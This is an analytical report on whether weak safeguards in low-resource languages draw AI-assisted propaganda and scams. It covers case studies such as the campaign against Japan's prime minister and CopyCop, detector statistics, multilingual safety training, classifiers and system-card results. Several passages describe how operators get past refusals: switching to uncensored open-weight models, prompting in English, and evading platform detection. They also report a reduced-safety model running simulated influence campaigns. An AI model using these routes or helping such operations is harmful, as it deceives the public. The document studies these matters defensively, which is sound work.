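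The evidence about training data is better. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a large web collection came from state media, counting public broadcasters as state media. The share was 17.8% in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen, 7.8% in Belarusian and 6.8% in Khmer, compared with 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese. Russia and China produce far more state media, but it makes up a smaller share because there is so much other text in Russian and Chinese.

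A high share of state media pages is not always a sign of propaganda. In Hausa, state media accounted for 7.0% of pages, but 97% of those came from editorially independent outlets. In Khmer, 85% of state media pages came from government-controlled outlets, making up nearly 6% of all pages collected in the language. The label "controlled" also needs care, because Li and colleagues apply it to the US government's foreign broadcasters, including Radio Free Asia, which has published in Uyghur.

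In the widest test of chatbots' answers, Chupilkin (2026), *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rate their agreement with ten pro-Russian and ten pro-Ukrainian statements about the war in Ukraine, in 112 languages. Each language's score was the average agreement with the pro-Russian statements minus the average agreement with the pro-Ukrainian ones, on a scale from −100 to 100, so a negative score favoured Ukraine. The models favoured Ukraine in every language, but by very different amounts. The score was −70 in Ukrainian, −54 in Swedish, −45 in Russian, −43 in Mandarin and −27 in Sango, where support for Ukraine was weakest.

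The Sango result could reflect Russian influence, since Russian operators have supplied radio propaganda in the Central African Republic, where the language is spoken. It could also reflect poor comprehension. A model that barely understands the statements will tend to rate both sides alike, which moves the score towards zero and makes the language look more pro-Russian. Chupilkin did not trace any of the differences to particular training texts.

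Chatbots can partly make up for missing sources by searching in other languages. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert who spoke to NPR, had seen chatbots find and summarise a debunking that existed only in Turkish. A Khmer speaker could similarly benefit from an English fact-check. But searching across languages can also bring in propaganda. When Li and colleagues had models retrieve state media articles about territorial disputes, the answers shifted towards the claims of the country whose media published them, and the shift was strongest with articles in English.

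## Whether weak safeguards draw misuse to a language market

Refusal training, safety classifiers and the sources that chatbots rely on all tend to be worse in languages with little text online. It seems to follow that propagandists and scammers will target speakers of those languages. The displacement claim is that misuse moves to these audiences when developers strengthen safeguards in English.

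Displacement is different from an overall increase. If AI makes propaganda cheaper to produce in every language, Hausa speakers could see more of it while English speakers see no less. The difference matters to developers because improving only the English safeguards makes Hausa speakers worse off if the displacement claim is true.

### Why misuse might move

An operator who is refused less often needs fewer attempts and so leaves fewer traces, as in the earlier example with two filters. Operators whose accounts last longer also spend less on replacing them.

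Weak safeguards tend to occur together. A language with little labelled text is likely to have poor refusal training and poor classifiers, and often few moderators and fact-checkers, so misuse becomes easier at several stages. Operators can exploit these weaknesses without knowing about them, by noticing that their accounts and posts stay up in one language and doing more of what works there.

The claim is most convincing when applied to people who can choose their market. A firm that rents out fake accounts can take clients in any country, and a scammer doesn't need victims from a particular one. If AI has removed the language barrier around countries like Japan, as some argue, these people have a further reason to expand there.

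Local operators often write prompts in the language of their audience, so weak safeguards in that language affect both the request and the output. But a supporter of a Bangladeshi party gains nothing by deceiving American voters, so better safeguards in English would not push that person towards Bengali. Weak safeguards in Bengali might instead make possible an operation that would otherwise not exist, which would increase misuse without displacing it from another language.

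### Why operators might stay where they are

Most propagandists want something from a particular audience. Antoniuk reports that the Russian operators of Dark Clark mainly wanted to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. Reaching even a large audience in Laos would not have helped them do that. Scammers are less tied to a place, but they need victims who have savings and a way to send them.

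An operator can also target the same audience but write the prompts in a different language. In the operations where OpenAI or Anthropic reported the prompt language, no operator had used a low-resource language.

Switching models may be even easier than switching languages. The 17 models that Quelle and colleagues tested in English differed by up to 82 percentage points in how often they promoted state propaganda, and *Beyond Spam Bots* (Bergmanis-Korāts and Chia, 2026) found a similarly wide spread among eight models. The prompt language changed Llama's compliance on Nigeria by only 31 points. Ministral 3B, one of the most compliant models in the test by Quelle and colleagues, complied 88% of the time and is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. For an operator whom Claude refuses in English, switching to that model is simpler than trying again in Nepali.

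Models with low refusal rates in a language can also write it badly, as in Somali. An operator who then has to pay someone to rewrite the text may not have saved anything.

These arguments address only part of the safeguard gap. GlobalLies found that Llama complied more often with requests for lies about some countries than about the United States, even when the requests were in English, and an operator keeps that advantage whatever the prompt language.

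### A simple model of the choice

The two sides disagree mostly about costs and about which alternatives are open to an operator. A small model makes this easier to see. Suppose an operator's return from a market is

$$R = V \times p - c$$

where $V$ is the value of the audience to the operator, $p$ is the chance that the content reaches it, and $c$ is the cost of the cheapest way to produce the content. Part of that cost is the time lost to refusals and bans.

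In an example with invented numbers, market A has strong safeguards and is worth 100, while market B has weak safeguards and is worth 85. Prompting in the local language costs 30 in A and 10 in B. For now, all the content gets through, so $p$ is 1.

| Situation | Return in A | Return in B |
|---|---|---|
| Operators can prompt only in the local language | 100 − 30 = 70 | 85 − 10 = 75 |
| One route costing 5 serves both markets | 100 − 5 = 95 | 85 − 5 = 80 |
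| The same route, and moderators stop 40% of content in A and 10% in B | 60 − 5 = 55 | 76.5 − 5 = 71.5 |

If operators can prompt only in the local language, B is the better target, as the displacement claim implies. A becomes the better target if operators can use one method for both markets, such as running an open-weight model without safeguards or prompting in English for output in another language. The production cost is then the same in A and B, so the gap in refusal rates no longer affects the choice.

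Adding moderators makes B the better target again. They affect whether the content reaches its audience, and an operator can't avoid them by changing the prompt or the model. A gap in moderation can therefore draw misuse to a market even if every AI model refuses equally often in every language.

The model also shows roughly how large each gap has to be to change which market is the better target. Without moderators, cheap local prompts would make B the better target only if the shared route cost more than 25. Translating a prompt or downloading a model costs very little, so the refusal gap probably matters only to operators who don't know how to do either. If the shared route costs 5 and moderators stop 10% of content in B, moderators in A need to stop only 23.5% to make the two markets equally attractive.

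The value of the audience can outweigh all of this. If A were worth 130 instead of 100, it would remain the better target even with 40% of the content blocked (73 to 71.5). A government in a dispute with one country may place almost no value on any other audience.

The assumption that an operator must choose between the two markets favours the displacement claim. Both returns are positive in every row of the table, so an operator with enough time and staff would attack both. Displacement requires a shortage of some resource, and AI reduces the shortage of writers and translators. Operators may still be short of accounts with real followers, which they have to build up separately for each audience.

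The model can also include a local operator in B who values the audience there at 20 and cares about no other. If weak safeguards cut the cost of an operation from 30 to 10, it becomes worth running, and B gains an operation without A losing one.

### The campaign against Japan's prime minister

In one case, outsiders can see what an operation did after ChatGPT refused to help. In mid-October 2025, a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help with a plan to discredit Sanae Takaichi, a Japanese politician who became prime minister later that month. According to OpenAI, Takaichi had criticised the state of human rights in Inner Mongolia, a region of northern China.

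The user's plan had six parts. Operators would post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi, and use fake email accounts to complain to Japanese politicians about immigration policy while posing as foreign residents. They would stir up anger about the cost of living, accuse Takaichi of far-right leanings, and draw attention to American tariffs and away from relations with China. They would also spread positive comments about life in Inner Mongolia.

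ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of October, the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, by then under way. The report covered five of the six themes, leaving out Inner Mongolia, and mentioned a hashtag that meant "right-wing symbiont". OpenAI's investigators found the hashtag on X, the blogging site Blogspot and the art site Pixiv, alongside memes about Takaichi. On one Pixiv account, four of the five cartoons were labelled as AI-generated, though OpenAI's models apparently did not make them.

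So the refusal led the operators to use different tools and delayed them by about two weeks at most. It did not lead them to target another country with weaker safeguards, which would have made no sense because they were angry with Takaichi in particular.

The first hashtag was in slightly awkward Japanese. In November, accounts posting the same memes switched to a more idiomatic version. The operators evidently had some trouble with the language, but they fixed the mistake within weeks and, as far as OpenAI could tell, without its help.

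Almost nobody saw the campaign. The most-watched of the YouTube videos that OpenAI found had four views by late November, and the most popular meme on Pixiv had 108. The user recorded that platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the first few days. The low reach after these removals fits the model's emphasis on moderation, but it isn't strong evidence for it, because OpenAI connected the campaign to Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese network that was already failing to reach real people in 2020. The posts might have failed even if platforms had left every account up.

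Refusals are also least likely to stop operators like a police force with hundreds of people working on propaganda. A single person with a free account might have given up or picked an easier target, and that would not have appeared in any status report.

### Operators who run their own models

The same user's documents suggest how the campaign could continue without ChatGPT. One monthly report mentioned 300 operators in the user's province and said local teams had tried DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, which recognises objects in images. OpenAI could not confirm this. The documents described the use of AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing.

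Easy access to models did not give the operators an audience. In one update, the user counted more than 50,000 of the operation's posts on over 200 Western platforms. Fewer than 150 of those posts, or less than 0.3%, had received more than 300 shares or comments.

More direct evidence comes from France. In *Propaganda Forensics*, Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026) collected 2,646 French articles, dated December 2024 to December 2025, from 84 websites that imitated news outlets. The sites belonged to CopyCop, a network that spreads material for a pro-Russian operation called Storm-1516.

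On 50 of the 84 sites, the operators had published scraps of the model's instructions or its comments on them. One article contained the model's ten-point checklist, in English, of what it had done. The points included rewriting the source article in French, removing references to other media, condemning Emmanuel Macron and Ukraine's leaders, and writing positively about Vladimir Putin. An automated search flagged 238 such articles, about 9% of the total, though the researchers did not check its accuracy against human readers. Anyone who had read the French text before publication would have noticed these mistakes, so the operators probably published much of it unread.

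The checklist suggests that the operators wrote their instructions in English for French readers, although a model can also switch to English unprompted. Either way, French refusal training was probably irrelevant. Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, concluded that CopyCop ran its own copies of Meta's Llama 3, most likely including versions modified not to refuse requests.

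Icard and colleagues tested this conclusion by having seven models rewrite both the CopyCop articles and ordinary French journalism. A model usually makes fewer changes to text that resembles its own. All three suspected Llama models changed the CopyCop articles less than the journalism, as expected if Llama had written them. But so did two Mistral models, one of which showed the largest difference. The test therefore supports the view that CopyCop used open-weight models of this general kind, but it doesn't identify which one.

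A model that refuses nothing has no safeguard gap between languages. If many operators use such models, their choice of audience can't depend on where refusal is weak. CopyCop used this approach in French, which has plenty of text and a large professional press.

### Campaigns aimed at the United States

Strong safeguards do not seem to have driven operators away from American audiences. In June 2026 OpenAI described two groups of users, both probably in China, who wrote prompts in Simplified Chinese and asked for content aimed at Americans.

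It named the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its members probably worked for a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments. They posed as Americans and posted comments, comic strips and edited pictures on X claiming that data centres were raising household electricity bills, often with links to real news stories. The second group, "Tech and Tariffs", produced comments and cartoons about American trade policy. Its instructions were to show Donald Trump in the cartoons and leave out Xi Jinping.

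Neither group seems to have gained much of an audience, and OpenAI put Tech and Tariffs in Category One of the Breakout Scale. Both are still evidence against the idea that operators avoid English-speaking audiences. The groups had political reasons to address Americans, and they typed in their own language.

ChatGPT refused at least one of the first group's requests in Chinese, for personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident. Chinese has more safety research than any language except English, so this refusal is weak evidence of what would happen in Hausa.

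The groups' choice of model is harder to explain. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, so the operators had to disguise their location to use it, and they could have used Chinese models instead. OpenAI says it can't determine why they didn't. Perhaps they thought ChatGPT wrote better English and accepted occasional refusals, in which case output quality mattered more to them than the safeguards.

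The operators did worry about being caught by social media companies. One report that the first group uploaded was about how to operate on Facebook. It recommended giving accounts believable daily lives, keeping backup accounts, and separating the accounts' activity so that Facebook would not detect the coordination. It also analysed how Facebook's recommendation and reporting systems worked. This is the best evidence in these cases that defences influence operators' plans, and it concerns Facebook's defences.

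The second group asked for content in English, Italian, Japanese and, for readers in Taiwan, Traditional Chinese. It didn't have to give up one audience to reach another, so campaigns like this would increase misuse in smaller language markets without reducing it in English.

### AI-written text in disinformation, by language

Individual cases can't show where most AI-written disinformation appears, so researchers have to take a large collection of false posts and estimate how many were written by AI.

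In *Beyond Speculation* (2025), Macko, Anantha Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimated the share of AI-written posts in MultiClaim, a collection of social media posts in many languages that match claims professional fact-checkers have examined. They trained two detectors and counted a post as AI-written only if one detector was certain and the other did not completely disagree. The share was 0.93% in 2021, 1.85% in 2023 and 2.15% in the early months of 2024.

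ChatGPT did not exist in 2021, so most of the 0.93% flagged that year is probably error, including text from older translation software. The researchers argue that at least 93% of the posts they flagged were AI-written, but that figure comes from test collections in which at least half of the texts were AI-written. It would be much lower for these posts, because far fewer of them are likely to be AI-written. On test posts from social media, the detectors caught 50% of AI-written texts and wrongly flagged 1.1% of human-written ones. If 200 of 10,000 posts were AI-written, the detectors would flag 100 of those and just over 100 human-written posts, so roughly half of the flags would be wrong.

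The increase over time survives this problem if the error rate stayed the same. A standard correction is

$$\text{true share} = \frac{\text{flagged share} - f}{t - f}$$

where $f$ is the share of human texts wrongly flagged and $t$ is the share of AI texts caught. Using the 2021 figure for $f$ and 50% for $t$ gives about 1.9% for 2023 and 2.5% for early 2024. AI-written posts were therefore increasing but still rare.

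The differences between languages are less certain. The highest shares were in Polish (4.7%) and French (4.2%), which both have a lot of text online. In a separate set of Facebook posts about the war in Gaza, the detectors flagged over 10% of French posts and about 4.7% of English ones, but under 0.5% of posts in Hebrew, Hindi and Arabic. If weak safeguards attracted AI-written propaganda, it would be more likely to appear in Hindi and Arabic than in French.

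But the detectors work better in some languages than others. One of them wrongly flagged so many human texts in Arabic, German, Italian and Russian that the researchers ignored its positive results in those languages, which makes the Arabic figure artificially low. A detector that often mistakes human Polish for AI would make the Polish figure too high. The comparison also combines posts from all years, so it can't show whether AI-written disinformation grew faster in languages with weak safeguards. It includes only languages with at least 1,000 posts, which leaves out the smallest ones.

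Detectors can miss most AI-written text in some languages. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, found that one well-known detector caught only 15.1% of AI-written texts outside English, so they used it only on English pages. If AI wrote 20% of the posts in each of two languages, and a detector caught 75% of the AI-written posts in one and 15.1% in the other, the posts it caught would make up 15% of all posts in the first language and about 3% in the second. Macko found a much smaller gap between languages, with three detectors together catching from 72% of texts in Ukrainian to about 75% in English, German and Slovenian. That test covered only European languages.

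Even a perfect detector would not show whether weak safeguards draw misuse to a language, because people use AI for honest writing too. Visokay and colleagues estimate that in August 2026, 32.8% of English web pages contained text that AI had written or edited, compared with 17.0% in other languages. More AI-written disinformation in English might therefore mean only that people use AI more in English. Macko and colleagues examined one collection of English news about American elections in which the detectors flagged 3.3% of the fake articles and 2.6% of the real ones as AI-written.

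A better test would compare AI's share of disinformation with its share of all text in the same language. Suppose AI wrote 6% of false posts and 12% of all posts in English, but 4% of both in Urdu. AI's share of false posts would be higher in English, but relative to its share of all posts, it would be twice as high in Urdu. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for low-resource languages.

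Counts by fact-checkers give a much higher figure than the 2% in MultiClaim. EDMO's *AI-generated disinformation is on the rise* (2026) covers 1,605 fact-checks that 38 organisations in a European fact-checking network reported for December 2025. Of these, 252 dealt with content made or altered with AI, a record share of almost 16%. The two figures don't conflict, because the fact-checkers were not counting text alone, and an AI-made video may attract more attention than an AI-written comment.

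The network's figures come from a monthly questionnaire, its staff told the EESC, an EU advisory body, in an interview. They depend on which organisations answer and what those organisations choose to investigate. A rise could reflect more AI disinformation or more interest in it among fact-checkers. The network covers the EU countries and Norway, so its figures provide no evidence about Amharic or Khmer.

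### What the public record leaves out

OpenAI and Anthropic see only their own users, so they can miss even large operations. The Takaichi campaign became visible only because the user came back to have a status report edited.

Misuse is also harder to notice in a language that few investigators read. The weak safeguards that might attract misuse can also help hide it, because an account with hundreds of blocked requests stands out, while the same operator looks more like an ordinary customer if the model seldom refuses.

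Finally, the company decides what to publish. It favours operations with an identifiable government behind them, an unusual method or a connection to the company's own concerns. For its October 2026 report, OpenAI chose two operations that used false fronts, and its June report covered attempts to influence American debates on AI, including false claims about OpenAI. This preference need not always work against small languages. An investigator might be keen to write about a propaganda campaign in Sango because it would be so unusual.

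There are also few published cases, and the prompt language is known for only six of the operations described earlier. If a fifth of all operations used prompts in low-resource languages, a random sample of six would still include none of them about 26% of the time (0.8⁶). If the published cases are at all typical, they are enough to reject the idea that most operations use such prompts, but not the idea that a sizeable minority do.

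Much of the detail about methods and results comes from operators' reports to their superiors, which may be exaggerated, as Dark Clark's were. The languages they used are more certain because the company can see those directly.

### A study that could settle the question

Comparing influence operations from before and after generative AI arrived is not enough to show that AI changed them. *Amplification to Synthesis* (2026) compared data from 2016 and 2024 and found a shift from mass repetition towards more varied and targeted messages. The shift is consistent with operators using AI but, as the paper notes, the comparison can't establish AI as the cause. Platforms, politics and the operators also changed in those eight years.

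A developer could run a much better test when it improves a safeguard. For example, it might strengthen refusal training in Swahili in March and in Hausa in September, choosing the order at random. Researchers would count misuse in each language before and after, and compare the change in Swahili with the change in languages whose safeguards had stayed the same. The random order would make it unlikely that the improvements all coincided with elections or wars.

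Counting only Swahili prompts would be misleading, because operators could respond to weak safeguards in several ways. The table shows what researchers would expect to see in each case.

| Measure | Operators move to other audiences | They prompt in English instead | They switch to another company's model | They give up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive prompts in Swahili, in the developer's records | Fall | Fall | Fall | Fall |
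| Abusive requests for Swahili output, in the developer's records | Fall | No change | Fall | Fall |
| AI-made falsehoods in Swahili on social media | Fall | No change | No change | Fall |
| AI-made falsehoods in other languages on social media | Rise | No change | No change | No change |

Only the first column describes displacement. Researchers can't tell from the developer's own records whether an operator has moved to another model or given up, so they would also need random samples of social media posts and native speakers to check them.

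Displacement would also distort the comparison. If Swahili and Hausa speakers were each the target of 100 operations a year, and a better Swahili safeguard led 30 operations to move from Swahili to Hausa, Swahili would fall by 30 and Hausa would rise by 30. Comparing the two changes would give a difference of 60, twice the actual fall in Swahili operations. The researchers would need at least one comparison language that the operators had no reason to move to.

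Researchers would also have to keep their methods constant. A better safeguard may catch misuse that the developer used to miss, so recorded misuse could rise even as actual misuse fell. The same reviewers should therefore apply the same rules to stored records from both periods. They should also group accounts by operator, because otherwise the Bengali operator's 29 accounts would look like a surge in misuse.

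New model releases often change refusal rates by accident, so developers wouldn't always have to stage the experiment. In the English test by Quelle and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 complied with 13.2% of propaganda requests, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. If a release changes refusal rates much more in some languages than in others, the developer could check whether misuse in those languages changed too. The main obstacle is that only the companies hold the records, but they could publish monthly counts of banned operators by prompt language and output language without revealing anyone's conversations.

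## What AI developers do about the gap

AI developers can train a model to refuse in more languages, add classifiers to catch what it doesn't refuse, and ban accounts that get past both. Training and classifiers both need examples in each language, and these are scarce. Investigators looking for accounts to ban depend less on language, because they can often link accounts by behaviour.

### Multilingual safety training

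The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, reports that safety training rarely happens in languages other than English. When it does, it covers only a handful of languages with plenty of available text (*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks*, 2026).

The cheapest way to get training examples in more languages is to machine-translate English ones, but translation can change what a request means. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) used Google Translate to translate harmful test prompts into the EU's official languages. Of 19 Latvian prompts that got an answer instead of a refusal, two had become harmless in translation. A model trained to refuse prompts like those two would learn to refuse harmless requests.

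Even a perfect translation of a training example keeps its original subject. An example about ballot fraud in Arizona, translated into Nepali, teaches a model to refuse Nepali requests for lies about Arizona. It may do less to stop a hoax about a Nepali politician, since GlobalLies found that models' compliance varied with the country the request was about as well as the prompt language.

Prompts written by native speakers can cover local subjects. Kanepajs and colleagues cite work by the research lab Cohere For AI in which just 900 prompts, half of them requiring local knowledge, cut the success rate of attacks by more than half. The lab reported results for six languages, all with plenty of text available, so the same number of prompts might have less effect in Hausa.

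The cost is small by developers' standards. If native speakers charged $50 a prompt (an assumed price), 900 prompts in each of the EU's 24 official languages would cost about $1.1 million. Kanepajs and colleagues put the cost of developing a frontier model at more than $100 million in 2024. Finding native speakers may be harder than paying them, particularly for languages with few researchers or annotators.

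Some methods don't need human writers. A developer can have a model generate its own safety examples in other languages, but Kanepajs and colleagues report that this made models reject more harmless prompts. Telling a model to "think in English" may make it safer, but it can also make it worse at tasks that depend on the local language.

Stricter refusal can burden the people it is meant to protect, because most users are honest and even a small rise in wrongful refusals affects many of them. The fix that Aziz and colleagues tested in low-resource languages raised the refusal rate by 23.3 percentage points for harmful prompts and by 2.9 points for harmless ones. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 requests are harmful. The fix would then stop about 23 more harmful requests and wrongly refuse about 2,900 more harmless ones, or roughly 125 for each harmful request stopped.

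Kanepajs and colleagues tested five models from 2024 with 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts in each of 24 languages. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 answered more harmful prompts in languages with less text online, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B showed no significant trend. None of the five refused harmless prompts significantly more often in those languages.

That isn't quite as good as it sounds, because the models refused many harmless prompts in every language. The fitted refusal rates for those prompts were about 40% for Mistral Large 2 and nearly 90% for Gemini 1.5. The researchers chose harmless prompts that looked harmful, so ordinary users would have seen far fewer refusals.

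A developer that improves its training in a small language may also struggle to check whether it worked. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) reviewed 37 sets of test questions. Of the 27 that measured safety, only seven focused on low-resource languages, compared with nine of the ten that measured general ability. Native speakers wrote all the material in only eight of the 37. The safety tests largely left out Central Asia, much of sub-Saharan Africa and the Indigenous languages of the Americas.

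Researchers can collect native-written material in these languages, as the tests of general ability show, but so far they have done so more often to learn whether a model is useful than whether it is safe.

### Safety classifiers

Meta's Llama Guard 3 officially supports eight languages: English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai. In GlobalLies, it flagged about as many requests for false news in Nepali as in English, but far fewer in Igbo. Neither Nepali nor Igbo is officially supported, so the list is a poor guide to how the classifier performs in unsupported languages.

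Mustafa and Wu argue that safety tests should measure how much harmless material a system flags, as well as how much harmful material it misses. Few published figures on disinformation give both measures by language.

Classifiers with fixed categories can also miss false news that defames nobody. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight classifier released in October 2025, instead applies a policy that the organisation using it writes in ordinary words. An election monitor in Kenya could write a rule about invented results from polling stations. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) includes a section on multilingual performance, but the monitor would still have to test the rule on real Swahili posts, including true ones.

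Developers apply their strictest filters to only some subjects. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, has classifiers that block certain requests about biology and cybersecurity and can pass them to an older model. Anthropic accepts that its cybersecurity classifiers will block some harmless work. A request for forty comments written as if by annoyed voters falls outside both subjects, so stopping it depends more on the model's training to refuse and on Anthropic's monitoring.

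Classifiers that anyone can download also partly answer the objection that open-weight models have no safeguards. A newspaper that runs its own copy of Llama can use Llama Guard to screen prompts and responses, but a propagandist can leave the classifier out.

### Account monitoring

The Kenyan and Bangladeshi operators described earlier both asked for text in batches of a fixed size, a pattern an investigator could notice without knowing Swahili or Bengali. Shared templates, timing and disguised locations can also be signs that one person runs several accounts.

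In one cybercrime case, Anthropic found several groups of accounts whose users it suspected of belonging to ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment. The users had their own tools and ways of working, and at least one spoke French. Anthropic concluded they were part of the same operation because their approaches and aims matched, from harvesting passwords and keys to extortion.

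Investigators can link accounts by their behaviour, but often can't tell from it what the accounts are for. The Kenyan operator, for example, also promoted retail brands. Someone has to read the text and know something about local politics to tell a covert campaign from a marketing agency. Investigators can use machine translation, but it tends to work worst in the languages where safeguards are weakest.

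Each developer also sees only its own users, and OpenAI notes that some operators use different AI models at different stages of their work. A company whose model is used for translation may never see the articles.

Sharing leads can fill some of these gaps, as OpenAI's tip about the Kenyan operator did. A website address or the name of a fake account is useful to another company whatever language the operation uses. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", which leaves Anthropic to decide when to share.

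Bans can come after the harm, as in Moldova, where the Sputnik editor kept access to Claude until after the vote. Anthropic says it uses each case to strengthen its safeguards and publishes the details so that other developers can recognise similar behaviour. This should help against the next operator who works in the same way, but it can't undo what readers have already seen.

A developer also cannot ban anyone from using a downloaded model. Monitoring still catches some people who could use one instead, such as the ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whose colleagues were already trying open-weight models. Operators who need the best writing or translation may keep risking detection as long as the monitored models are better.

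### Safety results by language in system cards

Developers publish the results of their own safety tests in system cards. In the card for Fable 5.1 and its restricted version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says it tested single requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. These are useful choices, since several of the operators described earlier wrote prompts in Russian or Chinese, but none of the seven is a low-resource language.

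The table shows the results most relevant to propaganda. Where it gives two figures, the first is for the model without extra instructions, which is how outside software can use it, and the second is for Anthropic's own chat product, which adds safety instructions.

| Test | Languages | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests in 16 policy areas | Seven, combined | 94.67% and 99.53% of answers harmless |
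| Harmless requests in the same areas | Seven, combined | 0% and 0.34% refused |
| 300 harmful election requests | Not stated | 99.67% and 100% of answers harmless |
| 300 harmless election requests | Not stated | None refused in either setting |
| Longer conversations about elections | Not stated | 90% and 88% handled appropriately |
| Simulated influence campaigns, using a version with reduced safety training | Not stated | Scores of 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32 in two scenarios |

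Combining the languages hides any gap between them, but simple arithmetic limits how large the gap can be. If each language had the same number of prompts, and every harmful answer were in one language, the harmless rate there would be

$$100 - 7 \times (100 - 94.67) \approx 63\%$$

while the other six scored 100%. So the combined figure of 94.67% is compatible with a serious weakness in Hindi, say. In the chat product, the same calculation gives a worst case of about 97%, so none of the seven languages can have been very weak.

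An extreme gap is unlikely even without the added instructions. Anthropic attributes most of the model's decline since Claude Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs, and says it grades these answers strictly. It also ran the tests without the real-time checks and monitoring it uses in its products.

The refusal rates for harmless requests are better news for people who use these languages. If the model refused none overall, it refused none in any of the seven languages. In the chat product, the rate for any one language could have been at most about 2.4%. These figures are Anthropic's best answer to the concern about excessive refusal, though they don't cover Somali or Yoruba.

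Extending the test to those languages would also require a separate label for gibberish, like the one in Dahir's Somali test, because Anthropic counts an answer as harmless if it doesn't help with the requested harm.

Anthropic also has a new test for influence operations, with 16 scenarios and ten conversations for each. In each conversation, a simulated user gradually reveals a deceptive purpose, and partial help counts as a failure. Some scenarios involve inventing citizen groups or adapting a government's message for a new audience. Others look like ordinary work, such as fixing code or sorting posts. These are much closer to what the Malaysian platform's operator wanted than a blunt request for propaganda would be.

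In these conversations, the model helped with legitimate messages for a social media campaign but declined to write a coordinated posting schedule or fill in past activity for the accounts. Anthropic does not say which languages it used, so the test provides no evidence of whether the model would respond the same way in Bengali.

The simulated campaigns show how much a model's score depends on whether it refuses. Anthropic assigned a version of the model with reduced safety training to run a campaign for several weeks on imitation social media, despite account bans and posting limits. In one scenario it tried to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting, and in the other it inflamed divisions within a country. This version scored close to the maximum in both, while Mythos 5 scored 24.0 and 23.5.

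The fully trained version refused both tasks. If it failed to refuse in some language, it would therefore give an operator more help than an older model that failed in the same way. But the targets were other copies of Claude playing people, so Anthropic treats the results as inconclusive about effects on real audiences.

The cards also describe newer models than the ones operators have mostly used. The influence operations that Anthropic reported in September 2026 used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none used Fable or Mythos. Anthropic replaced Fable 5.1 with Fable 5.2 in November. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the new card again has a section on malicious influence campaigns.

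In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model handles difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones. A model can improve overall in this way while making little or no progress in a small language. OpenAI gives a similar caution in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), noting that the absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

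In a summary published under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI describes Astra's training data as multilingual, with strong English coverage and substantial amounts of the EU's official languages and others. The description covers all the training data together and gives no proportions, so it doesn't show how much safety training the model had in Hausa or Persian.

Testing in many languages can be inexpensive. Kanepajs and colleagues paid $134.54 to put 24,000 prompts to five models in 24 languages. Human graders and good prompts written by native speakers would cost much more. But Anthropic has already run its tests in seven languages and could publish the results for each one.

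### The New Delhi commitments

In February 2026, at India's AI Impact Summit, companies signed two voluntary pledges called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* lists Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta among the signatories, along with the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. The article lists no Chinese company, although people running influence operations have tried open-weight models from DeepSeek and Qwen.

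The pledge relevant to the safeguard gap is called "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South*. Companies agreed to improve how they test their systems in underrepresented languages and cultures, especially in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The stated aim is to make models more reliable and accessible outside English-speaking markets.

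This wording covers ordinary performance at least as naturally as safety. A company could reasonably say it was keeping its promise if it tested how well its model answers farming questions in Marathi but never tested whether the model would write a false news story.

The other pledge, in which companies agreed to publish anonymous, combined data on how people use their systems, may be more useful for studying misuse. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* describes the pledge's purpose as providing evidence about jobs, skills and productivity. But companies could use the same kind of reporting to publish counts of banned influence operators by language.

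The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Nolan it was a good sign that there were any commitments at all, and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained that the official outcome left out many of the dangers discussed at the summit, such as loss of control and threats to child safety.

There has been little public follow-up on the commitments. The Frontier Model Forum's July 2026 brief cites them as recognition that multilingual testing is inadequate, but doesn't report what the signatories have done since. Anthropic, a signatory, published combined figures for seven widely used languages in its September card, which suggests that a signatory can still publish very little about the languages the commitments were meant to help.

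### What the Frontier Model Forum's brief offers for disinformation

The brief covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and advanced cyberattacks, but much of its advice would also improve tests of false news. It describes emerging practices and is not binding.

The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model separately from the finished product, because a failure could come from the model, the classifiers or both. In GlobalLies, the weak point was the model in Nepali and the classifier in Igbo. Testing only a product that combined the two would have shown failures in both languages, but not that they needed different fixes.

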